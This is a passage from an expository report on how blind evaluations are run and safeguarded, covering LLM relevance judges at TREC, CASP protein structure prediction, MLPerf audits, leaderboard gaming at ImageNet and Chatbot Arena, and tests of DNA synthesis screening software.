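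Judgements of language model output are also harder to reuse. A later search system may retrieve documents that assessors have already judged, but a later language model will write new sentences that somebody has to judge from scratch.

### Language models as judges

Using language models as judges can save labour. For the retrieval part of the 2025 RAG track, NIST's assessors had time to cover only 22 of the 105 topics and three runs from each group. The coordinators therefore also had models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the documents, and compared the resulting system rankings with those based on human judgments.

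The usual measure for this comparison is Kendall's τ. It takes every possible pair of systems and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order (C) and how many in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one exactly reverses the other. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reported a τ of 0.89 across 75 systems, meaning that model and human judgements put about 94% of system pairs in the same order. In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues also found close agreement when they averaged over all topics, but looser agreement on single topics.

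A model can rank systems well overall and still misjudge many documents, because its errors partly cancel out. The best automatic relevance judgements that participants submitted to TREC 2025 reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human judgements, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. How well a model ranks systems also depends on the measure used. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) found that, in Brazilian Portuguese collections, models reproduced the human ranking on some common measures but not on precision and recall over the first ten results.

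Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, argue that even the high overall correlations are misleading. A τ of 0.89 is high in large part because any judge could tell the weak systems from the strong ones, while researchers mostly want to know which of the good systems is best. In the 2025 results, for example, human and model judgements agreed on the top two retrieval runs, but a run from Johns Hopkins University placed fourth under the human judgements and eighth under the models'.

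They also object that a model that judges relevance does the same job as a search system that ranks documents. A participant could use the judge's model to sort its results before submitting them, and would then score well for agreeing with the judge, whether or not the results would satisfy a human reader. A team from the University of Waterloo entered such runs to expose the problem. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports some success in preventing this circular scoring by tying the judgements to source documents and using a different family of model as the judge. This helps only if participants do not also use that family.

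Models can also write the topics. For the 2025 track on half-remembered items, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026) reports a τ of 0.737 between the ranking of systems on model-written topics and the ranking on topics from NIST's assessors. The two rankings agree on the order of about 87% of pairs of systems, which is too little for one kind of topic to replace the other safely.

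NIST has not accepted automatic judging as a substitute for human judges. Its *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) describes such methods as "research topics rather than accepted practice", though necessary for work on written answers. Anyone proposing such a method must explain how they will validate it, and a correlation with past TREC rankings is not enough. A new track in 2026, TREC Auto-Judge, tests automatic judges. Participants receive other tracks' runs with the names removed, predict how the systems will rank, and submit their judging software through TIRA, a platform that runs it. The organisers compare the predictions with human judgements that become available only after the conference, so the judging models cannot have been trained on those judgements.

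### Who will do the judging

Automatic judging has become more attractive as NIST's resources have shrunk. At the start of 2026, the head of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which houses TREC, said the laboratory had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions, and a spending bill in Congress would cut another $13 million from its laboratories.

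The 2025 conference also moved from NIST's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to a video meeting in December. A 43-day federal government shutdown had ended on 12 November, but Soboroff and Awad mention only "an uncertain and challenging calendar". NIST scheduled the 2026 conference as an in-person event on 16–18 November, with seven tracks instead of ten, although it had merged two sister programmes on video and language into TREC.

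NIST plans to continue TREC in 2027, but it no longer promises to pay for human judgement. Every proposed track must have a plan for writing topics and judging results that does not depend on NIST's resources. Outside funding has a precedent from the 2000s, when Bill Hersh of Oregon Health & Science University won a National Science Foundation grant to pay experts to judge the results of a genomics track. Coordinators who cannot raise such money will have to find volunteers, judge fewer topics or rely more on models for judging.

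## CASP: blind tests of protein structure prediction

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994, and it has run every two years since. Participants compute the shapes of proteins whose structures nobody has published yet, and independent scientists compare the predictions with laboratory measurements. Unlike TREC, which has to find people to decide which answers are right, CASP uses measurements that laboratories were going to make anyway.

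A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, fairly cheaply, but measuring the shape is much harder. Most laboratories either fire X-rays at crystals of the protein or image frozen samples with an electron microscope, and a single structure can take years. A reliable way to compute the shape from the sequence would save much of that work.

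Moult told Chen in an interview for *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that the field would have pursued some enthusiasms for years if CASP had not clearly shown that they were duds.

### Borrowing unpublished structures

Before each round, the organisers ask laboratories for structures they have solved or expect to solve soon. CASP calls these structures targets and collected about 1,300 in its first sixteen rounds. A laboratory gives CASP the sequence and agrees to keep the structure out of papers, preprints, conference materials and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, until the predictions are in. According to PDBj's *Call for Targets*, a laboratory can also mark a structure as a CASP target when depositing it in the archive and have it held for eight weeks. In return, the laboratory is invited to co-author a paper in the special journal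 issue on the round.

For CASP17, the 2026 round, CASP accepted target proposals until 10 July and asked for the measured positions of the atoms by 1 September. A laboratory could therefore still be finishing its measurements while participants worked on the sequence. This protects against contamination better than keeping finished answers secret, because some targets have no finished answer that could leak. First Proof, a later test of AI systems, applies the same idea to unpublished mathematics.

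The method still depends on laboratories not disclosing their structures. Even when a target is unpublished, the archive may already hold a similar structure, known as a template, which a system can adapt to get a good score. This is legitimate, and biologists often do it, but the score is then weak evidence of how the system would do on a protein unlike any other. Training on private data could make the problem worse, because outsiders could not tell which targets resembled structures in the training data. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) mention in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the OpenFold3 project is seeking access to drug companies' private structures for training.

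Drug companies also supplied test material for the 2024 round of CASP. Roche provided 208 structures of proteins with small drug-like molecules attached, and Idorsia provided 20. These were the first such sets CASP had obtained from companies.

### From release to results

CASP posts the sequences on a public web page on working days and automatically sends them to prediction servers, which are programs that run on participants' own computers and reply without human help. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, servers have 72 hours for most of their targets, while groups that use human judgement usually have two weeks. Like TREC's "automatic" label, the separate server track is meant to identify results produced without human intervention. The short deadline leaves less time for a person to intervene, but CASP still cannot see what happens on a participant's machine.

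A team may normally submit up to five predicted structures, called models, for each target and marks one as its first choice. If assessors score only that one, the team gains nothing if another of its models happens to score higher. Selective reporting was a problem on Chatbot Arena because developers could benefit from the luckiest of several attempts.

In 2026 CASP released protein targets in two stages. Many proteins work in complexes, groups of chains that fit together, and participants first had to work out how many copies of each chain there were. CASP then released the complexes again with those numbers. Three days later, participants were due to receive a large set of models from MassiveFold, a team that runs versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, thousands of times per target. MassiveFold had also supplied about 8,040 models for many targets in 2024, which helped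 some weaker groups catch up but generally did not improve the best results.

Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. Assessors may not compete in the parts of the experiment they judge, and participants may not contact them directly. Assessors can add new measures, which gives them some influence over who comes first. To limit this influence, CASP also applies the previous round's measures where possible, and it publishes all the predictions and numerical results.

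Participants must describe their methods in an abstract, which CASP publishes. The rule is "no abstract - no recognition by the assessors and no talk at the conference." Companies give up little by complying, since an abstract can outline a method without handing over the program. The organisers of the Virtual Cell Challenge, a newer competition to predict how cells respond when researchers silence a gene, also made submitting code voluntary. They told Chen that they wanted to make taking part as easy as possible, because much of the research happens in industry.

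### How GDT_TS works

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds how far each residue, meaning each amino acid in the chain, is from its correct position. It then calculates the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and takes the average:

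GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a protein has ten residues, and the prediction places them 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.6, 3.5, 5.0, 7.2 and 12.0 Å from their correct positions. Three are within 1 Å, five within 2 Å, seven within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å. The score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60. The actual program calculates the best fit separately at each cut-off, but the arithmetic is the same.

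An older measure, root-mean-square deviation, is the square root of the average squared distance. In this example it is about 5 Å. If the last residue were 30 Å out of place instead of 12, the deviation would double to about 10 Å, although nine-tenths of the prediction had not changed. GDT_TS would stay at 60, so it is a better guide to whether most of the shape is right when one end of the chain is badly wrong.

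GDT_TS distinguishes poorly between very accurate predictions. A residue that is 0.9 Å off counts as much as one that is 0.1 Å off, so a prediction can score 100 without matching the measured structure exactly. The measured structure also contains errors, and above a certain score nobody can tell whether it or the prediction is closer to the real protein. GDT_TS also covers only the main chain and ignores the side groups that branch off it, which often matter for designing drugs.

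### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and came first in predicting the structures of proteins that had no usable template. CASP describes that round as the first in which participants correctly computed the overall folds of most proteins. A summary in NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, calls the improvement dramatic and attributes it to machine learning, but says accuracy was "still seldom competitive with experiment."

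That changed in 2020, when DeepMind's second system, AlphaFold 2, predicted structures for 70 of nearly 100 sequences as accurately as experimental methods, according to The Decoder. Chen puts typical GDT scores before 2020 in the 30s to 50s and AlphaFold's in the 90s. The earlier range fits the hardest proteins, because participants had long done better when they had a template to copy. Even so, Moult called the size of the improvement "just astonishing."

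DeepMind kept AlphaFold on its own computers and sent CASP only the predictions. These were enough to establish the central claim, because DeepMind could not have copied or trained on structures that were still unpublished, and its academic rivals had received the same sequences. Moult said in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* that the company had picked a problem on which it could show clearly, to itself and the world, whether it had succeeded.

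The predictions could not show how the system worked, how much computing it needed or whether anyone else could get the same results. DeepMind did not publish a full account of its 2018 system until January 2020, more than a year after the conference. After the 2020 round it gave a talk and a short abstract, then published the full paper and code seven months later, in July 2021. Until then, academics who wanted to use the method had to rebuild it from an outline. David Baker's group at the University of Washington did so, and released its own system, RoseTTAFold, in the same month as DeepMind's code.

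AlphaFold 3 drew the sharpest criticism. DeepMind described the system in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code, and offered a public server with limits on its use. Researchers protested in an open letter to the journal that they could not properly test the system or build on it. DeepMind released the code that November and made the model's weights available for academic research.

CASP could have prevented such delays by requiring entrants to release their code, as critics of secrecy might prefer. But DeepMind might then not have entered, and the field would have learned later that the problem was largely solvable. Accepting entries without code was reasonable for a test of accuracy. However, a blind test does not replace publishing the method, and the release of AlphaFold 2 allowed a further check. In 2024 ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2, still achieved a high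 median score on single proteins.

### CASP16 and the signs of a plateau

In CASP16, the 2024 round, 110 research groups from 22 countries submitted more than 128,000 predictions using 200 methods. The assessors scored results for 101 targets. Most groups, including nearly all the successful ones, built on some version of AlphaFold.

AlphaFold 3 came out during the round, and many groups adopted it. The organisers also compared entrants' predictions with those from its public server, so they could use a company's system as a benchmark without anyone outside DeepMind having a copy of the model.

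| Task | Best results in CASP16 | AlphaFold 3 compared with participants |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Near the limit set by experimental error | Slightly behind the best group |
| Protein complexes | Much better than in 2020, but with room to improve | Slightly behind the best group |
| RNA | Poor without a template | Behind the best group |
| Proteins with small molecules attached | Often accurate, with some large failures | Ahead of every group |

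Scores for single proteins barely rose from 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limit of what experiments can confirm. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that participants missed no overall folds. The best single entrant, Yang-Server, beat AlphaFold 3 mostly because it had fewer bad failures, not because it did better on easy targets. It was an automatic server, whereas methods with human input had won for much of CASP's history.

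Complexes are a different matter. CASP scores them by which residues touch across the boundary between two chains. It combines precision (P) and recall (R), the measures that TREC uses, but counts contacts instead of documents:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a system predicts ten contacts and eight are among the twelve real ones, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is about 0.73. In 2024, the best prediction for each target had a median F1 of about 0.8 across targets. This was a little higher than in 2022, but the 2024 targets may have been easier. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that more than 30% of the targets were very difficult, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly.

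Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict. Systems like AlphaFold look for pairs of positions that have changed together during evolution, which suggests that they touch, but an antibody and its target have no such shared history. One group did unusually well by combining AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, although it still scored poorly on three of the eight antibody complexes.

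The best deep learning methods were no better than traditional ones at predicting the structure of RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. Lack of training data is a likely reason, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024.

The results on small molecules show how much success can depend on the choice of targets. AlphaFold 3's typical error was just over 1 Å, roughly the accuracy chemists need to choose which compound to make next. But the drug companies' proteins were well known, and the archive already contained fragments similar to many of the molecules. A separate study found that such methods become far less accurate on unfamiliar complexes. Participants also predicted binding strength poorly. The best ranking had a Kendall's τ of only 0.42 with the measured ranking, and giving participants the correct structures did not help.

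So "plateau" covers two situations. The test has little left to measure for most single proteins, whereas predictions for RNA, antibodies and molecules that switch between several shapes could still improve a lot but have not yet done so.

### CASP17 and harder targets

CASP responded by looking for structures that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong. In its 2026 call for targets, it told laboratories that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 produces a good model of it, and added, "If it struggles, we want it." The organisers particularly wanted antibody complexes, RNA without known relatives, and very large proteins.

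This should make the test more useful for finding weaknesses, but less fair as a comparison with AlphaFold 3. Suppose AlphaFold 3 and a rival each get 80% of proteins right and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up only of AlphaFold 3's failures, AlphaFold 3 would score 0% and the rival 80%. The real distortion is smaller, because the rule is not a strict filter and most rivals share AlphaFold's weaknesses. The procedure also leaks a little information, because a laboratory that checks its protein on the public server shows Google the sequence before CASP releases it, though not the structure.

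CASP listed 269 registered groups, 74 of them servers, in a count it published during the season. This figure counts entries, so it is not comparable with the 110 research groups of 2024. By the time of the count, CASP had released 35 RNA targets, more than the 31 proteins and protein complexes in the first stage, which shows how far the programme had moved from its original problem of predicting protein structures.

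CASP planned to publish the results a day before its conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first on single proteins, on complexes overall and on immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies. The team was also the best at predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel to generate candidate structures and then selects among them.

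The supercomputing centre that supplied this information was part of the winning team, and the report gives ranks without scores. Ranking first on immune complexes does not mean the predictions were accurate enough to use. The approach fits a pattern from 2024, when at least one group had a good answer for almost every small-molecule target but most individual methods failed often. A system that can pick the right candidate from several programs should benefit from that.

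### Who pays for CASP

CASP offers no prize money, but it needs staff and computers to collect the targets, check the submissions and calculate the scores. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the University of California, Davis, paid for this from 2012. The award for 2024 was $638,990. If the grant paid that much in both years of a round, organising the round cost about $1.3 million, or roughly $10 per prediction submitted in 2024. CASP costs this little because other people have already paid to measure the structures, which is the expensive part.

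That grant's project period ended on 31 May 2025, before CASP17 began. Some NIH support may have continued, since CASP's website still named the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences as a sponsor in 2026. Google DeepMind, a past winner whose software most participants now build on, has also helped fund the evaluation with a one-time gift to CASP.

Donating to CASP does not give a donor access to the answers, because laboratories hold the structures and outside assessors judge the predictions. Anyone can recalculate the scores once the structures are public. Decisions made before the scoring, such as which kinds of molecule to include and how much participants must disclose, are harder to protect from a donor's influence. A coordinator who hopes for a second gift might hesitate to demand code from the donor. No single competitor dominates CASP's scientific advisory board, whose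 members include John Jumper, who helped create AlphaFold 2 and is listed under Google DeepMind, and academics such as Baker whose groups develop rival methods.

The emphasis on AlphaFold 3's failures also suggests that the organisers have not been protecting DeepMind's reputation. They could still reduce suspicion by publishing the size and terms of any gift from a participant and by seeking money from several competitors at once.

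DeepMind may have less reason to give again. By August 2026 it had dissolved its AlphaFold team, and Jumper had announced a move to Anthropic. AlphaFold had brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American. DeepMind has already proved itself at CASP and gains little from another round, but the academic groups working on RNA and antibodies still need the test.

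## MLPerf: companies run their own tests under audit

MLPerf is a family of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. In TREC and CASP, participants submit answers for someone else to score, but an answer does not show how long it took to produce. MLPerf participants therefore time their own systems on their own hardware, and most of the rules exist to make the results believable to customers and rivals.

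MLCommons, a non-profit association with more than 125 member organisations, coordinates MLPerf. MLCommons (2026) reported over 90,000 MLPerf results as of March 2026. Most participants are chipmakers, server manufacturers and cloud companies, and they pay for their own machines and engineers. The checks on them are most detailed for inference, which means running a trained model.

### The model and the load generator

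In the closed division, everyone runs a model equivalent to a published reference version. Dell, one of the participants, explains that they may store the model's numbers less precisely to make it faster, but may not retrain it. The open division allows almost any model and, according to MLPerf's *Submission Guidelines*, has no accuracy target or compulsory compliance tests, so its results are much harder to compare.

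MLCommons supplies a program called LoadGen, which sends the queries, times the replies and writes the logs. Participants receive LoadGen's random seeds only about a week before the deadline. An early version of MLPerf's inference rules bans software that recognises the test and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests, and software that encodes anything about the test inputs.

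A participant could still gain speed by letting the answers get worse, so each closed test has an accuracy target. For GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model in the 2026 tests whose weights anyone can download, the notes on Inference v6.0 (MLCommons, 2026) set targets of 82.92% on a mathematics test, 74.95% on graduate-level science questions and 84.68% on programming tasks. Everyone runs the same model, and the score shows only whether a participant has made it less accurate while speeding it up, so it is not a serious weakness that all three tests are public, as it would be in a comparison of new models.

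Participants measure the speed of GPT-OSS on a different task, summarising medical articles. This was the first MLPerf inference test to use separate material for speed and accuracy, which meant a participant could run the model carefully for the accuracy test and carelessly for the speed test. MLCommons closed this loophole with two compliance tests. One asks the system the science questions while it runs in its speed-test settings. The other requires the average length of the summaries, in tokens (words or parts of words), to be within 10% of the reference average, because a system could otherwise get through more requests by writing less.

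Participants run the compliance tests themselves and upload the logs. If a test suggests a problem, they have to explain it to the reviewers.

### From run to publication

A company registers at least eight weeks before the deadline. After its runs, it assembles the logs, a description of the hardware and software, and the code. A checking program looks for missing or invalid files before the company uploads the package. MLPerf's general rules, in a version from 2024, give this example of a schedule:

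| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deadline (a Friday) | Participants submit everything by 1 pm, and all of them receive a summary of the results at 1:30 |
| Week 1 | Participants inspect one another's code and file objections; auditors report |
| Week 2 | Participants answer the objections, and the review committee rules on them |
| Week 3 | Participants hand in corrected code and have a last chance to withdraw results |
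| Week 4 | MLCommons publishes all remaining results and code together |

Every participant must review at least one other submission. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. Participants sit on the review committee and may vote on their own cases. The rules call this a "balance of interests", since people who understand the code well enough to judge it mostly work for competitors. If discussion doesn't settle a case, each participating organisation gets one vote. Non-participating officials break ties, and if none can, a random number generator does.

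Rivals have a strong motive to find faults, but they could agree to overlook a shortcut they all use. The rules don't require the committee to include an outside customer or academic. Participants can also depart from the rules by a two-thirds vote.

The code must be complete enough for others to reproduce the result. If a company enters a system as "available", customers must be able to buy or rent it, and its software must be available too. A company may enter a product before it goes on sale, but must submit it again once it is available. If the company does not, or the product is slower than before, MLPerf marks the earlier result invalid.

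### Audits and corrections

An auditor can check more than the reviewers can. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes the procedure, in which the auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and either connects remotely to the participant's machine or directs the participant's staff over a shared screen. The session takes at least four hours and can take several days. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the submission, chooses which tests to run again, and compares the new speeds with the submitted ones. By convention, a difference of more than 2% is material.

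The auditor can also test whether a system is cheating by returning stored answers, which is faster than computing them. To check, the auditor can ask the participant to make a small change to the model, such as removing a layer. A system that runs the model should then give bad answers at about the same speed as before. If the answers stay good, they probably did not come from the model.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often these checks catch a problem. The committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, and MLCommons deletes the private record of a round when the next one comes out. A participant whose result fails review can withdraw it before the public sees it. After publication, any MLCommons member can challenge a result, but only if correcting it would lower performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the challenge, and if it passes, they appoint an investigator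 with no conflict of interest.

In early 2024 an older organisation, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), invalidated more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors. Intel's compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, had used advance knowledge of one of the test programs to speed it up. SPEC still has no independent auditors for its 2026 processor tests. It requires results to be reproducible but assumes that the tester "is honest". MLPerf's auditors are meant to catch special treatment of a test program before results are published.

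Anyone with enough money can also buy or rent the machine and repeat the test. AMD publishes instructions for rerunning its entries. In Inference v6.0, nine of its partners submitted results on AMD chips that were within 4% of AMD's own, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. Those partners sell or use AMD's chips, so they are not neutral. Google makes chips that compete with NVIDIA's but also rents out NVIDIA's chips, and it published results for both in the November 2026 training round (Google, 2026).

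### What companies may advertise

TREC bans the use of its results in advertisements, whereas MLPerf expects companies to use theirs in marketing and regulates the wording. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let anyone run the tests and publish a score, but only members and approved partners can have it reviewed. Everyone else must put "unverified" next to the score and wait two weeks after the official results before publishing. Companies may not compare MLPerf results with those from other tests. If MLCommons complains about material that breaks the rules, they must take it down within three business days. MLCommons can also criticise them publicly, bar them from future rounds or permanently mark their results as non-compliant.

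In July 2026, for example, the cloud company CoreWeave announced a verified speed of 441,740 tokens per second on 68 NVIDIA chips, and also 6,496 tokens per second per chip. The second figure is the first divided by 68, but MLCommons did not verify it, as CoreWeave says in a footnote. Under the November 2025 version of the guidelines, the word "unverified" should appear beside the score itself. CoreWeave left it out of the announcement's main text, although it presents speed per chip as the more important measure.

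Companies also choose which tests to enter, so MLPerf permits some selective reporting. The Decoder noted that NVIDIA's results with 288 chips had no AMD counterpart, and that AMD's comparisons covered only the models it had submitted. Trying many configurations and keeping the fastest does less harm here than in a test that scores a model's answers, because a customer can use the fastest configuration too. Luck also matters less. If repeated runs of one configuration vary by 0.5% (one standard deviation), the fastest of 27 will on average beat the configuration's mean speed by about 1%, which is within the auditors' tolerance.

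### ImageNet and Chatbot Arena

Contests without this kind of review have had more trouble with repeated attempts. In ImageNet, an academic contest in image recognition, participants labelled 100,000 test images with their own systems and uploaded the labels to a server, which returned a score. The rules allowed two uploads a week, because participants could learn a little about the hidden answers from each score. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to upload results at least 200 times in under six months. They asked the team not to take part for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

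Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against Google's 4.82%. Chance alone would give a score on 100,000 images a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 entries were equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would score about 0.18 points better than average, which is three-quarters of Baidu's lead. Versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect of luck was probably smaller. But the team could also have used the scores to tune its system. Opening more accounts was enough to get round the limit.

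Chatbot Arena's rules went further and let some companies test privately and withhold scores, as with Meta's 27 variants. Singh and colleagues investigated this using records of about two million votes between pairs of models, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site in which they asked the unnamed models to identify themselves. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the attributions are not certain. The researchers then entered private variants of their own to measure how much a company could gain by choosing the best one.

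The study also found that companies with many models on the site received more of its data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the votes and questions, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. To find out whether such data helps, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use, a mismatch that MLPerf's rules for available systems are meant to prevent.

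Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each company to perhaps three variants at a time. The site's operators denied treating anyone unfairly. They said that any company could submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. They also objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so gains there need not carry over to human votes.

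The objection about ArenaHard is fair, but the argument about unreleased models does not answer the main criticism, because the operators could have kept those models anonymous and still reported how many variants a company tried before choosing one. MLPerf also lets participants withdraw results, but by then every rival has seen them.

### What carries over to private language models

In March 2026, MLCommons introduced MLPerf Endpoints, which extends its speed tests to services that customers reach through an API. The tester needs only the service's web address. Companies can submit at any time instead of waiting for a round, but MLCommons kept peer review and audits. NVIDIA (2026) published results from version 1.0 in November.

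Anyone who pays for a proprietary model can time it in the same way. Checking that the service is running the model properly is much harder. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) ran six open-weight models on its own machines and compared their accuracy with that of 103 commercial services offering the same models. Of these services, 24 scored lower by more than chance would explain. Providers may have reduced the precision of the weights, limited the length of answers or introduced bugs. Nobody outside the company can make this comparison for a proprietary model, because there is no independent copy.

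Some of MLPerf's rules would work in a test of what private models can do. A coordinator could require complete logs, show every participant all the results before publication, and label scores that nobody had checked. An auditor under a non-disclosure agreement could also watch a company rerun its model on new questions without receiving the weights. But the auditor would have no public reference to confirm that this was the model customers get. Cruz and Aji would let owners of closed models take part through an API if they commit to a fixed version, but the coordinator would have to trust them to keep that commitment.

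Review by rivals would be much less effective for private language models. A competitor can repeat a speed test by buying the same AMD or NVIDIA machine, but it cannot buy a copy of a private model. It can send the same questions through the API if the coordinator reveals them, but the owner may have changed the model since the test. If the answers differ, the rival cannot tell whether the original score was false or the model has changed.

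## Blind tests of DNA synthesis screening software

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to their design. Nearly all orders are harmless, but someone could order genes from a dangerous virus, or the gene for a toxin. Many manufacturers therefore check who their customers are and run each order through screening software, which looks for similarities to known dangerous sequences. If the software flags an order, staff investigate before deciding whether to fill it.

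Several organisations make DNA synthesis screening software, and some sell it and keep their methods or databases private. A coordinator needs dangerous sequences to test the software. The results are also sensitive, because a list of the sequences each product missed would help the people the software is meant to stop.

The first difficulty was agreeing on the right answers. Beal (2024) develops screening software at BBN, a company that also took part in DARPA's first speech tests. Beal describes how four software makers and two DNA manufacturers began by asking which sequences they all considered dangerous, which was hard because their programs reported results in different ways. The group belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA manufacturers, and published its prototype test in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler,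 Bartling and colleagues, 2024).

### Six programs on one NIST test

NIST then built a larger test, described in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025). The test had 999 DNA fragments, each 200 base pairs (letters of the genetic code) long. Of these, 499 came from disease-related genes of bacteria and viruses that the US government regulates, and 500 came from harmless organisms. NIST shuffled the fragments, replaced their names with numbers and kept the answers to itself.

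Four developers took part by output submission, meaning that they received the fragments, ran their own software and returned "flag" or "no flag" for each one. They were the companies Aclid, Battelle and BBN, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. NIST ran the other two programs itself. It installed the open-source program SeqScreen on its own computers and sent queries to SecureDNA, whose private database stayed on a remote server. The small study therefore used three testing methods, depending on what each developer was willing to release.

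The main measure was sensitivity, the share of dangerous fragments that a program flags, which TREC calls recall. Accuracy is the share of all fragments that a program correctly labels as dangerous or harmless. NIST sent each developer a detailed report on its own program, but the published results identify the programs only by letters in random order.

| Program | Sensitivity | Harmless fragments wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
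|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| B | 96.6% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| C | 99.6% | 2.2% | 98.7% |
| D | 99.8% | 3.3% | 98.2% |
| E | 95.2% | 0.6% | 97.3% |
| F | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

These tests keep the names of the programs anonymous, whereas NIST archives every TREC run under the participant's name. Anonymity spares companies embarrassment in front of competitors and also serves a security purpose. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, argue that disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which manufacturers might let an order through. But a manufacturer choosing software cannot tell whether a product is program A, which missed one dangerous fragment, or program E, which missed 24. The maker of E knows its score but is under no public pressure to improve it.

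The scores are high partly because NIST chose fragments that it considered clear cases. All six programs agreed with NIST on 923 of the 999 fragments, and a majority vote among them would have classified every fragment correctly. Laird and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the government's definition of a dangerous sequence, or to different reference databases. An earlier version of one program wrongly flagged many more harmless fragments, but its results became similar to the others' after the developers harmonised their databases. The test therefore shows mainly that the programs apply the same official definition. It provides little evidence about how they handle threats that the definition leaves out.

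After seeing these results, NIST set pass marks of 95% for sensitivity and 75% for accuracy, which every program could reach. A program that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity but would still fail, because its accuracy would be only 50% on a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless fragments. The accuracy mark is still lenient, since a program that caught every dangerous fragment could wrongly flag almost half of the harmless ones and pass. NIST sensibly considers a missed threat worse than a false alarm, but too many false alarms can tire the staff who check them and lead them to overlook a real threat.

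NIST later published all 999 fragments. They came from public databases, so publishing them revealed little, but they can no longer be used as a held-out test.

### The weakness Microsoft found

The second study used far more sensitive material. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Working only on a computer, they used publicly available AI tools to produce thousands of redesigned versions of a known toxin. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run the designs through their screening systems, which did not detect them.

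The researchers then widened the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. According to heise's *Study*, they tested four screening systems on more than 75,000 designs. The software makers and the two manufacturers were partners in the project. The software makers tested and then improved their own products, so none had to give its software to Microsoft or a competitor.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that the existing software could not reliably detect the designs and that the improvements helped greatly. Wittmann told a Microsoft Research podcast that the original results had varied by product, and that in some cases the software flagged barely any of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis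 Orders*, reports that after the improvements, the products flagged an average of 97% of such designs.

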